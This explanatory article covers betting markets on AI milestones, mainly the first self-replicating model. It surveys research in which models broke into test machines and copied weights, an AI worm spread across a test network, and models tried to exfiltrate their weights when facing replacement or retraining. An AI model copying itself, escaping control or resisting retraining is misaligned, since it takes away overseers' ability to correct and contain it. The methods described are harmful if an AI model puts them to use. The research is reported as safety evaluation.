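# Prediction markets and bets on AI milestones, with the first self-replicating model as the main case

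## What a bet on an AI milestone is

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Sport and elections draw most of the trading, but traders can also bet on artificial intelligence, such as which company will have the top-ranked model at the end of the month or when a new model will come out. The two leading exchanges are Kalshi and Polymarket. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US regulator, oversees Kalshi and Polymarket's US exchange, but not Polymarket's separate international exchange. Other sites collect forecasts without real money at stake. Manifold users bet play money, while Metaculus combines the forecasts its users submit, without any trading.

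One event people bet on, through yes-or-no contracts, is the first AI model to copy itself from machine to machine outside a laboratory. People can disagree about what counts as this event, which is rare with a football match, and it could go unnoticed for some time.

### The contract and its price

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a certain company releases a new model by June 30 trades at 30 cents. A buyer can gain 70 cents or lose 30. If such events happened three times in ten, the buyer would break even over many purchases, paying $3 for every ten contracts and collecting $3 from the three winners. Traders therefore read the price as a 30% chance, usually called the implied probability. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) gives the same explanation using a 40-cent contract, but cautiously says that the price "is meant to represent"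 the likelihood.

The argument for taking the price seriously is that anyone who knows better can make money by correcting it. Suppose the contract trades at 30 cents and a trader who follows the company closely puts the chance at 45%. The contract is worth 45 cents to her, so she expects to make an average of 15 cents on each one she buys at 30. She buys from the cheapest seller first, then from sellers asking 31 and 33 cents, and her buying raises the price until it nears 45 and she has no reason to continue. A trader who puts the chance at 20% has the opposite motive. He can buy the NO side for about 70 cents and thinks it is worth 80, so his buying pushes the price down.

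How much a trader can earn by correcting a wrong price depends on liquidity, which is how much people can trade before the price moves noticeably. If sellers offer only 500 contracts below 45 cents, the first trader can expect to earn at most $75, which will not pay for a week of research. When liquidity is low, correcting a wrong price may not be worth anyone's trouble, so the price can stay wrong for months.

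Real quotes also give a range rather than a single probability. *Best AI Prediction Market Sites of 2026* (2026), an affiliate guide on the website of the sailing league SailGP, lists a Kalshi contract from the summer of 2026 on when Google would release its model Gemini 3.5 Pro. YES cost 50 cents and NO cost 56, so buying both would have cost $1.06 and paid back $1. Buying NO at 56 cents amounts to selling YES at 44, so the implied chance was between 44% and 50%. Analysts usually take the midpoint, which is 47%. The same guide lists a Crypto.com contract on whether Anthropic would list its shares on a stock exchange before OpenAI did, with YES at 91 cents and NO at 22. Ignoring fees, the range is 78% to 91%, which a chart would reduce to one figure near 85%.

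Every contract has resolution criteria, the written rules that define the event, the deadline and the sources used to judge whether it happened. Resolution is the decision, under those rules, that the answer is YES, NO or void, and settlement is the payment that follows. A trader who buys YES is betting that the criteria will be met, and they may differ slightly from what the contract's title suggests.

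### Who can see the outcome

AI questions fall into three kinds, which differ mainly in who is in a position to see what happened and how soon.

A capability question asks whether an AI system can do something, or which system does it best, and a test or demonstration settles it. Questions about benchmark scores and release dates belong here, as do the "best AI model" contracts, which are the most regular AI bets on the large exchanges. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) describes how these contracts work. Kalshi and Polymarket both use the text leaderboard of Arena, a site that ranks models by asking users to compare their answers. For the December 2026 contracts, Kalshi checks the leaderboard on December 31 at 10 a.m. Eastern time and Polymarket checks it at noon. The leaderboard is public, so anyone can see the outcome at the same time as the exchanges.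 If a tie remains after every other tiebreaker, Polymarket settles it by the alphabetical order of the companies' names. On November 24, Polymarket's price for Google to lead at the end of that month was 97.25%, with Anthropic at 1.45%.

Even a question this clear can mislead traders. Polymarket's contracts are on companies, while Kalshi's are on individual models. In July and September 2026, Anthropic won on Polymarket, but every contract Kalshi had listed for the month settled NO because Kalshi had not listed the top model. The same thing happened with Google in October. Someone who was right about the leading company could therefore have lost their whole stake on Kalshi. The contract also measures something narrower than its title suggests, which is partly why everyone can check the answer. Arena counts users' votes, and according to an analysis of prediction markets in the magazine Asterisk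 (2026), AI experts do not regard it as a credible measure of which model is best.

Other contracts are conduct questions, about what a company or government does, such as whether a developer pauses training, whether a legislature passes an AI law, or whether Anthropic or OpenAI lists its shares first. Laws and share listings leave a dated public record, usually on the same day. A training pause is harder to verify. The company's staff know at once, but outsiders learn of it only when the company announces it or somebody talks, and the announcement may not make clear how much of the work stopped.

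Incident questions are about whether something happened in the world, such as a model escaping, spreading or causing damage, and they depend on reports and investigation. The exchanges list many outside AI, and Asterisk's examples include "US bank failure by January 31?" and whether the United States will have at least 10,000 measles cases in 2026. Regulators announce bank failures and health agencies count measles cases, so a trader knows in advance where the answer will come from. A comparable AI question might be whether a model will copy itself onto a stranger's server before the end of 2027. The first people able to notice would be the developer's security staff, the cloud company renting out the server, or the server's owner. Any of them could take weeks to understand what they had found, and a developer might have commercial or legal reasons to say little about it, so the deadline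 could pass before the event is reported. The price of an incident contract therefore reflects both the chance that the event happens and the chance that somebody detects it, reports it and persuades whoever resolves the question in time.

### What "self-replicating" can mean

Self-replication, in the sense that matters here, is an AI system setting up a working copy of itself on another machine, where the copy is able to do the same again. The thing that has to move is normally the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model; whoever holds the file can run the model. Several quite different achievements go by this one name, and they form a ladder:

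1. Separate steps. In separate exercises, a system gets into another computer, transfers a large file, or starts up a model there. Nobody has asked it to put the steps together.
2. One copy in a test. The system carries out the whole sequence on machines that researchers have prepared, and a working copy runs at the end of it.
3. A chain in a test. The copy makes a further copy, and that one makes another, with no person stepping in between.
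4. Spread in the wild. Copies appear on real machines whose owners did not agree to take part.
5. Lasting survival in the wild. The copies keep running and replacing their losses for weeks or months while owners, cloud companies and authorities try to remove them.

Under a strict reading of the definition, a self-replicating model must produce a chain of copies, each made by the one before. A single copy shows that the original could replicate, but not that the copy can, since the new machine may lack the memory, passwords or network access that the original had. Researchers and journalists often call a model self-replicating after a single copy. Published experiments have already met more than one of the weaker versions of the milestone, so a headline about "the first self-replicating AI" could refer to any of several laboratory results or to an outbreak on other people's computers, which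 would have very different practical implications.

Contracts with the same title, such as "Will an AI self-replicate by 2027?", can require different levels of self-replication to pay out. Suppose a research group reports that a model, told to copy itself across a test network, did so once. A contract on "a published demonstration of an AI system copying itself" would pay $1. Contracts that require a chain of copies or spread in the wild would pay nothing yet.

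The ladder also includes different kinds of question. The three laboratory rungs are capability questions, where somebody runs a test and writes it up, and others can inspect the logs or repeat it. Spread and survival in the wild are incident questions, which have the usual detection problems. A contract on a higher rung can cost more than one on a lower rung with the same deadline. A model that spreads in the wild must be able to make one copy, but it could spread before anyone had published the test that the lower contract requires.

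What a model must do to replicate itself depends partly on whether its weights are public. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so copying one requires no theft. A model whose developer keeps the weights private would first have to get them out of the developer's control, which is known as self-exfiltration. If a system copied only its surrounding software and kept sending queries to the developer's servers, the model itself would stay on those servers, and the developer could stop every copy by closing an account. Whether that counts as replication depends on the resolution criteria.

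### Where the trading is

Trading volume on these exchanges has grown very fast, but the usual measure overstates what traders spend because it counts every contract at the $1 it might pay, regardless of its price. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Volume* (2026) puts Kalshi's trading from October 20 to November 18, 2026 at $114.8 billion by that measure, while traders paid $25.4 billion, or about 22 cents a contract. Kalshi had 76% of all prediction-market volume in those weeks.

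Most trading on prediction markets is on sport. Pew Research Center found that between July 2024 and April 2026 sport made up 80% of the volume on Kalshi and 39% on Polymarket. Sport, politics and cryptocurrency together made up about nine-tenths of the volume on each exchange, and the remaining tenth included AI, the weather, the economy and what celebrities will say on television. Monthly volume on the two exchanges rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July, and *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) attributes most of the rise to sport. On Sunday, September 13, American professional football alone accounted for 59% of prediction-market volume, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume* (2026). *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) reports that about $68 billion of Kalshi's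 roughly $142 billion in third-quarter volume involved parlays, which are bets that combine several outcomes and pay only if all of them happen. Gouker also reports, however, that contracts on subjects other than sport rose from 15% of trading at the broker Robinhood in the second quarter to about 30% in the third.

Within AI, most of the visible money goes to monthly markets on which laboratory leads. Polymarket's version drew about $202 million from August 2025 through October 2026, and Kalshi's about $12 million, according to DeFi Rate. Asterisk, which sorted the exchanges' markets up to March 2026, counted only $25 million in markets on the leading laboratory. Polymarket's contract drew more than that in December 2025 alone, so Asterisk's filters probably left much of the money out. Trading in these markets has fallen even as the exchanges have grown. Polymarket's contract drew $36.3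 million in December 2025 and $4.2 million in October 2026. Kalshi's drew $96,867 that October, roughly one dollar in every million traded on the exchange.

None of these breakdowns gives a figure for AI incidents, and the indirect evidence suggests very little trading. SailGP's list of the AI contracts on offer covers model rankings, company valuations, share listings and acquisitions, but not accidents. The guide makes money by referring customers to the exchanges, so SailGP had no motive to leave out a popular type of contract. In January 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on forecasting, listed questions that important disagreements depend on, including "Will AI be misaligned?", and suggested that the big exchanges may not have them. The column notes that some of these questions lie far in the future and some are hard to resolve.

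Distance in time cannot be the main obstacle, though. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) reports that by early November 2026 traders had already put $3.1 billion into the 2028 presidential election, more than the $2.7 billion they traded on that month's midterms. The presidential election probably attracts traders because it has famous candidates, daily news and an outcome that needs no defining. Asterisk's count of what it calls risk-monitoring markets fits this explanation. It found 2,821 markets on wars, epidemics, bank failures and similar risks, with $3.8 billion in total volume and a median of $82,000 each. Geopolitical risk was the largest category. The essay, whose author runs a company that sells AI forecasting as a rival product, concludes that a story must already be large before it attracts enough traders for a useful price. But a price on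 AI replication would be most useful before the story breaks. The exchanges also choose which questions to list, whereas Manifold lets its users write their own, so a person who wants a market on a particular rung of the ladder will probably have to open it on Manifold, in play money.

Kalshi's early questions on COVID-19 are perhaps the nearest precedent for a thinly traded market in incidents. From 2021 the exchange ran weekly contracts on case numbers and vaccinations, much as forecasting experts had recommended, and they averaged $8,000 each. One contract was on whether Germany would pass 35,000 cases in the last week of December 2021. It traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit and resolved YES.

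## What has been shown about AI self-replication

AI models that researchers told to spread have broken into test machines and installed working copies there, and some of those copies have then done the same. As of October 31, 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a case outside a test. Headlines about the tests usually leave out details that a bettor needs: whether a person told the model to copy itself, whether the researchers had made the target machines easy to break into, and which model's weights it copied.

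### Two early results that seem to conflict

In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* that two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1-70B and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, could copy themselves. The researchers gave each model software for running commands on a computer, told it to replicate itself and left it to work alone. A trial succeeded if it produced a separate running copy with the same functions as the original. Success rates were between 50% and 90%, according to Gadget Review's *Why Your Local AI Just Learned to Self-Replicate*. The Fudan team published a further study in March 2025, in which a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded 70% of the time, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

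None of these models had to break in anywhere, because each already had access to the place where the copy would go. In the 2024 study, that place could be another folder on the same computer. The models copied their own weights and had to deal with errors along the way, but self-replication in the sense used here requires a copy on another machine.

In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, concluded, by contrast, that the models it tested could not yet replicate fully, though they were getting better at parts of it. Its paper *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, divided replication into four areas: acquiring resources such as computing power, getting weights out of a developer's control, setting up a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running. The team instructed the models to do tasks from each area and scored each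 task separately. The models were good at tasks like navigating the website of a company that rents out computers, but struggled to set up copies on new machines and to keep access to those machines.

Pan and colleagues ran the whole sequence under easy conditions, while the AI Security Institute tested harder steps that the Fudan models never faced, but tested them separately. The institute cautioned that success on every component task would not guarantee the ability to replicate from end to end. Even a model that manages each of ten steps 90% of the time will finish all ten only 35% of the time. The strongest model in RepliBench, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. A model can meet that standard while succeeding on only 7% of single attempts. The institute's measure of replication ability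 rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to Air and colleagues.

### Breaking in and making a chain

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published the first test in which an AI agent had to break into a machine and copy a complete model onto it. Each run used two simulated machines on an isolated network. One held the agent, and the other ran a website with a security flaw the researchers had planted. In a single written instruction, the researchers told the agent to break in, find login details and install a full copy of a model on the second machine, along with the software the model needed to act on its own. The agent had to find the flaw and work out the rest without help. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

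The table gives the results for this first step, from one machine to the next. Some models refused the task in many runs. Air and colleagues exclude those runs from their headline rates, but the last column includes them.

| Model acting as the agent | Weights it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
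| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
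| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |

Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81% by installing an Alibaba model whose files the researchers had left on the first machine. It could not copy itself, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights on its own servers, as OpenAI does with GPT's. The 81% therefore shows that Claude was good at breaking into an unfamiliar machine and setting up a model there. It does not show whether Claude could get its own weights out of Anthropic, which would probably be much harder. Among the models that copied themselves, the best rate was 33%.

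Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring what a model is able to do, because the Qwen models often stopped refusing when the researchers described the task as a security exercise, and anyone who holds a model's weights can train the refusals away. The lower rates, which include refusals, are closer to how often a model would replicate itself when simply asked.

Copying the model was usually harder than breaking in. Qwen3.5-122B took full control of the target in 30 of the 47 runs it did not refuse, but finished the copy in only nine. The later failures typically happened because file transfers took too long or the model ran out of working memory, and Air and colleagues think better supporting software would help. Newer models also did far better. The success rate rose from 6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

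Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make another copy. In one test, they saved a successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B exactly as the agent had left it, restarted it and gave it a new target with a different flaw. It succeeded in 9% of runs. The copies it made succeeded against a third target in 6% of the runs they did not refuse. If those rates can be multiplied by the 19% for the first step, an unbroken chain of three copies would happen about once in a thousand tries.

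The second test was a single run on rented machines in four countries. The researchers gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made one in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India, which was working when the researchers ended the experiment. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. However, the researchers had rented every machine, put a different flaw in each, and arranged for each copy to find its next target under the same name. They report no success rate for this test. If Qwen3.6-27B had a 33% success rate at each step, about one attempt in 27 would complete all three copies.

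One successful chain shows that such a chain is possible, but the success rates are a better guide to how far an outbreak would spread. At those rates, most chains of these models would probably have died out quickly.

### Spreading through a network

A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to another. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so owners can stop them by patching the flaws those attacks use. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine it targets. The team, led from the University of Toronto, released it on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices. They had given the machines security flaws of kinds common in real companies.

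The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening. On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Copies made further copies for an average of five generations and a maximum of seven. The worm also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that had become public only after the model's training ended.

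These chains are much longer than Palisade's, but not every infected machine received a model. A language model needs a GPU, a type of chip, to run quickly, and most of the simulated machines did not have one. When the worm reached a machine with a GPU, it installed a copy of its weights. On the others it installed only the surrounding software, which sent its prompts to an infected machine that had a model. The 20.4 is therefore the number of copies of the worm, and there were fewer copies of the model. However, the infected machines did not depend on any outside company, so no developer could have stopped them by closing an account.

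The worm spread because Guan and colleagues designed it to. They used an open-weight model small enough to run on one GPU and wrote extensive software around it, which divided the attack into phases, kept notes and supplied technical advice when the model needed it. They think this software is why the small model did so well when earlier tests had found such models too weak. They left out anything that would help the worm hide, so the results provide little evidence of how it would do against defenders who were looking for it.

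Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 467*, headed his account of the work "Self-sustaining and self-replicating AI viruses are here", which is accurate for an isolated network. The claim is also harder to check than Palisade's. Air and colleagues published their code and logs, while Guan and colleagues have kept the worm within the team because its code would be useful to criminals. They are arranging for vetted researchers to request access.

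### Cheap household devices

Both of these tests needed at least some machines with powerful chips. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 12, 2026), Zhou and Freeman, both researchers at Anthropic, asked whether small models could spread without such chips, across devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. They concluded from several separate experiments that such models "may be months away" from being capable enough to do so.

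One experiment tested whether a model could get another model running on unfamiliar hardware. An agent with 9 billion parameters succeeded on 8 of 9 types of hardware. The agent was Qwen3.5-9B and it installed Llama 3.1-8B, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, so this was not a model copying itself either. The researchers also let models leave notes for later copies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

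In another experiment, Zhou and Freeman ran a model with 26 billion parameters on 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model, so each ran a small part. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) a second, so a 500-word answer would take nearly half an hour. The researchers divided up the model and installed it themselves, so the experiment shows only that a small model can run on such devices.

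To test actual spreading, the researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices. They started a worm on one and told it to find the others, copy itself to each and set up a working model there. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and, according to 华尔街见闻, seven in the fifth. No other open-weight model completed the whole process. Smaller ones could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them, much like the models in RepliBench.

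GLM-5.2 did not copy itself, though, because it was too big for the simulated devices. It stayed on a separate server and directed the installation of an 8-billion-parameter model, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) and 华尔街见闻 together report. Shutting down that server would have stopped the spread. The devices also had an entry point that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper limit on what would happen with real devices.

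Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models, meaning those with up to 30 billion parameters, will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their past rate. This estimate is for passing the simplified test, which uses unlocked devices. They say only that small models capable of real replication "may be possible soon after". A real outbreak might not be visible at once. They expect the number of infected devices to double every few days, and if it doubled every three days, a worm would take two months to spread from one device to a million.

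Critics responded within a day or so. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and head of the software company CIQ, pointed out that the researchers' own software had started the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread and that the targets had no password. In a post on X that Nolan quotes, he called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and wrote that it had still not shown what its headline claimed. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the technology site The Register raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, instead took the research as a reminder to watch for thresholds of this kind.

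Kurtzer is right that the experiment did not show a model replicating itself. However, Zhou and Freeman had stated most of the limits he listed in their own post, and their claim was about what small models might soon be able to do. They disagree mainly about how much the separate experiments show about a model that combines these abilities. One model can run on television boxes, and a different model can spread a third one across unlocked machines. These results make a small self-replicating model more plausible, but the forecast depends on a small model directing its own spread, which has not yet been shown.

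### Copying without instructions

In every test so far, people either told the model to spread or built software for that purpose. The tests are therefore most relevant to an outbreak that starts when someone, such as a criminal, deliberately releases a self-copying system, which would not require a model that tries to escape on its own. Of the open-weight models that completed Palisade's test, the two smaller ones run on a chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent.

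An outbreak could also begin with a model that decides to copy itself, though there is less evidence for this, which Air and colleagues review. When Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models access to a computer cluster and put them under operational pressure, over half of the models tried to replicate. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, depending on the set-up, compared with 0.5% in a comparison group.

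Researchers designed all of these situations to give the model a reason to copy itself. The AI Security Institute watched for attempts in its own evaluations and reported no spontaneous ones up to 2025, even as the models became much more capable of succeeding. Air and colleagues accept that current systems may have no lasting motive to replicate, but they think this could change as companies train models to pursue long-term goals on their own.

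A model acting on its own would face more obstacles than a criminal would, such as having to copy its own weights out if they are private, and finding enough hardware to run on. An incident contract that counts any self-replicating model, whoever started it, therefore seems more likely to resolve YES through deliberate release than through a model acting on its own.

### How far the tests resemble real networks

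Security experts have mostly accepted that the models did what the researchers reported, but doubted that it would work elsewhere. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, told The Guardian that Palisade's test environments were in many cases "like soft jelly". He thought the research was valuable, but that the outcome would be less frightening in a better defended environment.

Air and colleagues largely agree with the criticism of their targets. Each had one simple flaw and none of the defences that companies normally use, such as software that detects intruders. After the first break-in, the agent could also find stored login details that gave access to the whole machine, which is rare on real websites. They answer that other research already covers how well AI can break into systems, and that they set out to test the copying that follows. This is a fair justification of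 the experiment, but estimating the chance of an outbreak requires knowing how well AI can do both against real defences.

The size of a model's weights is another obstacle. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a company's network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them thought a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate at present, and worried more about human attackers using AI. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B are about 119 gigabytes. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine at companies that work with AI, and that the agents moved the files in several ways, which makes the transfers harder to recognise. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while the security firm Mandiant, which they cite, found that companies take a median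 of ten days to detect an intruder.

Air and colleagues think the main obstacle is probably finding servers to copy to, which they did not test because they gave the agent the name of its target. On the real internet, an agent would have to find servers that have suitable chips, are reachable from outside and have a flaw it can exploit, and few servers meet even the first condition. Zhou and Freeman's work matters here because models that could run on cheap devices would have far more machines to copy themselves to. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, mostly television boxes and cheap routers, has already reached more than two million machines without any help from a language model, according to 华尔街见闻.

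*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight abilities and tendencies that could lead to people losing control of AI. Three of the authors independently rated whether each study measured what it meant to measure, whether it covered the whole ability, and whether its findings would carry over to the real world. They gave the evidence on autonomous replication a low rating, "Speculative", because only two studies dealt with it and their findings conflicted.

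That rating is already out of date, because the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025 and so omits the 2026 tests by Palisade, the Toronto team and Anthropic. Its two replication studies are most likely the Fudan work and RepliBench, given their dates and opposite findings. The 2026 tests would probably raise the grade, since two of them joined the steps together and produced copies that made further copies. "Speculative" also describes the quality of the evidence, and Uuk and colleagues warn against reading their grades as probabilities, so the rating is not a reason to sell a contract at 10 cents.

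One of their criticisms does apply to the newer work. No study they examined scored high on whether its findings would carry over to the real world, and they suspect that no responsible study of the most dangerous abilities can. Researchers cannot responsibly release a self-copying model on the internet to measure how far it spreads. Tests can become more realistic, but traders will probably have to price real-world spread without ever seeing a full trial.

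### Whether it has happened in the wild

As of October 31, 2026, the public record contains laboratory tests and commentary on them, but no confirmed case of a model copying itself across machines without their owners' consent. *AI models are approaching the ability to replicate autonomously* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a newsletter article from October 14, also described fully independent replication as unproven. AI agents have carried out real attacks. For example, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) reports that an autonomous agent system broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026, carrying out the attack from start to finish. Such an attack is not by itself a case of self-replication, because an agent can break into a company without leaving a copy of its model behind.

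The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence against self-replication in the most recent months than in earlier ones. If a small worm had begun to spread in October 2026, it might still have been on only a few hundred devices at the end of the month. Owners of devices such as television boxes would have had little reason to check them for a language model.

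## Choosing where to bet

Someone who wants to bet on whether an AI will replicate in the wild before 2030 could use a real-money exchange, a play-money market, a site that scores forecasts, or a private bet. Metaculus, which scores forecasts, already has the question in a community called AI Warning Signs. On Manifold, which uses play money, *AI Warning Signs* has the same wording and resolves whichever way Metaculus does. Both versions require an AI system to copy itself onto at least 50 devices without continued human control. At least one copy must make a further copy, and at least ten of the devices must have a different owner from the rest. Deliberate and accidental releases both count.

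| Where | Who can post the question | How you forecast | What you win or lose | Main weakness for this question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, Polymarket | The exchange | Buy or sell contracts | Cash | It may never be listed, or may attract no traders |
| Manifold | Any user | Buy YES or NO shares | Play money | Small bets can move the price a long way |
| Metaculus | The site, or users who run a community there | Enter a probability | A score | Little reward for doing research |
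| Private bet | Any two people | Agree on odds and stakes | Whatever they agreed | No running price, and the loser may not pay |

### Order books

Unlike Kalshi and Polymarket, some smaller markets have let anyone open a question. *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025) reports that users could bet on niche subjects without delay, but also posted duplicates, badly worded questions and, on Augur in 2018, bets on assassinations. Exchanges that screen questions avoid most of this, but a question on AI replication has to wait until one of them thinks it worth listing.

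Kalshi and Polymarket use an order book, a list of the prices at which people are willing to buy and sell. Suppose that on the replication contract the highest bid for YES is 6 cents, while sellers offer 100 contracts at 14 cents and another 300 at 20 cents. A chart of the midpoint would show a 10% chance. But a trader who wants 200 contracts immediately must pay $34, an average of 17 cents each. She could instead bid 10 cents and wait, but she might never find a seller at that price.

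Every contract needs a trader on each side. Kalshi creates a new contract when one trader will pay, say, 10 cents for YES and another will pay 90 cents for NO. It holds the combined dollar and gives it to the winner. In Polymarket's original design, a trader could also pay $1 for a YES share and a NO share together, then sell the one she did not want. The exchange takes no risk under either method, so the first person to arrive with good information cannot win money from it and has to find another trader who disagrees.

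Finding someone to trade with can be very difficult on neglected questions. Chen and Pennock, in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, describe a "chicken and egg" problem in which few people trade because few others do. Posting an order can be a mistake, because it reveals what a trader thinks and has little chance of being accepted. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, collected 3.29 million Polymarket market records up to September 2026 and found trades in only 74% of them. Gaps in the data account for some of the rest, but listing a question does not guarantee that anyone will trade on it.

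### Manifold's automated market maker

New Manifold users get 1,000 mana (Ṁ1,000), the site's play money, which they cannot exchange for cash. The person who wrote a question normally resolves it, and moderators overrule the decision only in exceptional cases.

Prediction market users have opened several questions on AI replication. Manifold's *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?* required a chain of three computers, each infected by AI software on the one before. It attracted 108 traders and resolved NO. Manifold's *When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against user intent?* depends on the first evidence that is "compelling (to me)", so traders are betting partly on how the market's creator will judge the evidence.

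A trader on Manifold does not have to wait for someone to take the other side. The site first checks for limit orders, which are standing offers from other users to trade at a stated price. It fills the rest of the bet from an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and trades from a pool of YES and NO shares. Manifold's *Maniswap* explains the basic method. If the pool holds y YES shares and n NO shares, the program keeps their product constant:

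y × n = k

and the implied probability of YES is

P = n / (y + n)

When someone bets Ṁ10 on YES, the program turns the money into ten YES shares and ten NO shares. It can do this safely because one YES share and one NO share are together always worth Ṁ1. It adds the shares to the pool, then gives the trader as many YES shares as it takes to bring the product back to k. The pool now has fewer YES shares and more NO shares, so the price of YES is higher.

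A small bet can move the price a lot when the pool is small. Suppose the creator of a replication question puts Ṁ100 into the pool. It starts with 100 YES shares and 100 NO shares, so their product, k, is 10,000 and the price is 50%. Sceptics bet Ṁ100 on NO, which leaves 200 YES shares and 50 NO shares and lowers the price to 20%. A newcomer then bets Ṁ50 on YES, a twentieth of her free starting balance. The pool briefly holds 250 YES shares and 100 NO shares, and the program gives her 150 YES shares to bring the product back to 10,000. That leaves 100 of each and returns the price to 50%.

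If the true chance is 20%, another trader can profit by pushing the price back. He would have to stake Ṁ100 on NO for 150 shares worth Ṁ120 on average, an expected gain of Ṁ20 that he might not collect until 2030. Few people would spend an afternoon researching the question for that. If the pool had been ten times as large, the newcomer's Ṁ50 would have moved the price only from 20% to 23%.

A long trading history does not prevent such jumps. Manifold's *Does a market's liquidity increase as more people trade?* explains that earlier trades have paired up YES and NO buyers, so a new bet has to be matched with whoever is willing to trade now. The size of the pool and the limit orders near the current price are therefore better indicators than total volume of how far a bet will move the price.

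The version that Manifold runs adds a weight. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, the program keeps the weighted geometric mean y^p × n^(1−p) constant, where p is the probability the creator chose at the start. A pool with equal numbers of YES and NO shares then has a price of p instead of 50%, so a creator can open a question at 10% without wasting shares. A user's post from October 2025, *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares*, confirms that yes-or-no questions still worked this way.

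The replication market that copies Metaculus shows how little attention such a question can get. In January 2025 it had 17 traders, Ṁ2,410 of trading and a price of 82%. By April it had gained one trader and Ṁ5 of trading, and the price was still 82%, although the Fudan team had published its second replication study in March. With so little new trading, it is more likely that hardly anyone was looking at the market than that traders had considered the study and found it unimportant.

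### What it costs to keep a question open

Someone who wants a useful price on a neglected question can pay for one. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, designed an automated market maker whose sponsor knows in advance the most it can lose. The method is usually called the logarithmic market scoring rule. For a yes-or-no question, the program tracks how much traders have paid with this cost function:

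C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

Here q₁ is the number of YES contracts that traders hold, q₂ is the number of NO contracts, ln is the natural logarithm, and b is a number the sponsor chooses. A trader pays the difference between C after her purchase and C before it. The price of YES at any moment is

e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

so it starts at 50%, when nobody holds any contracts, and rises as people buy YES.

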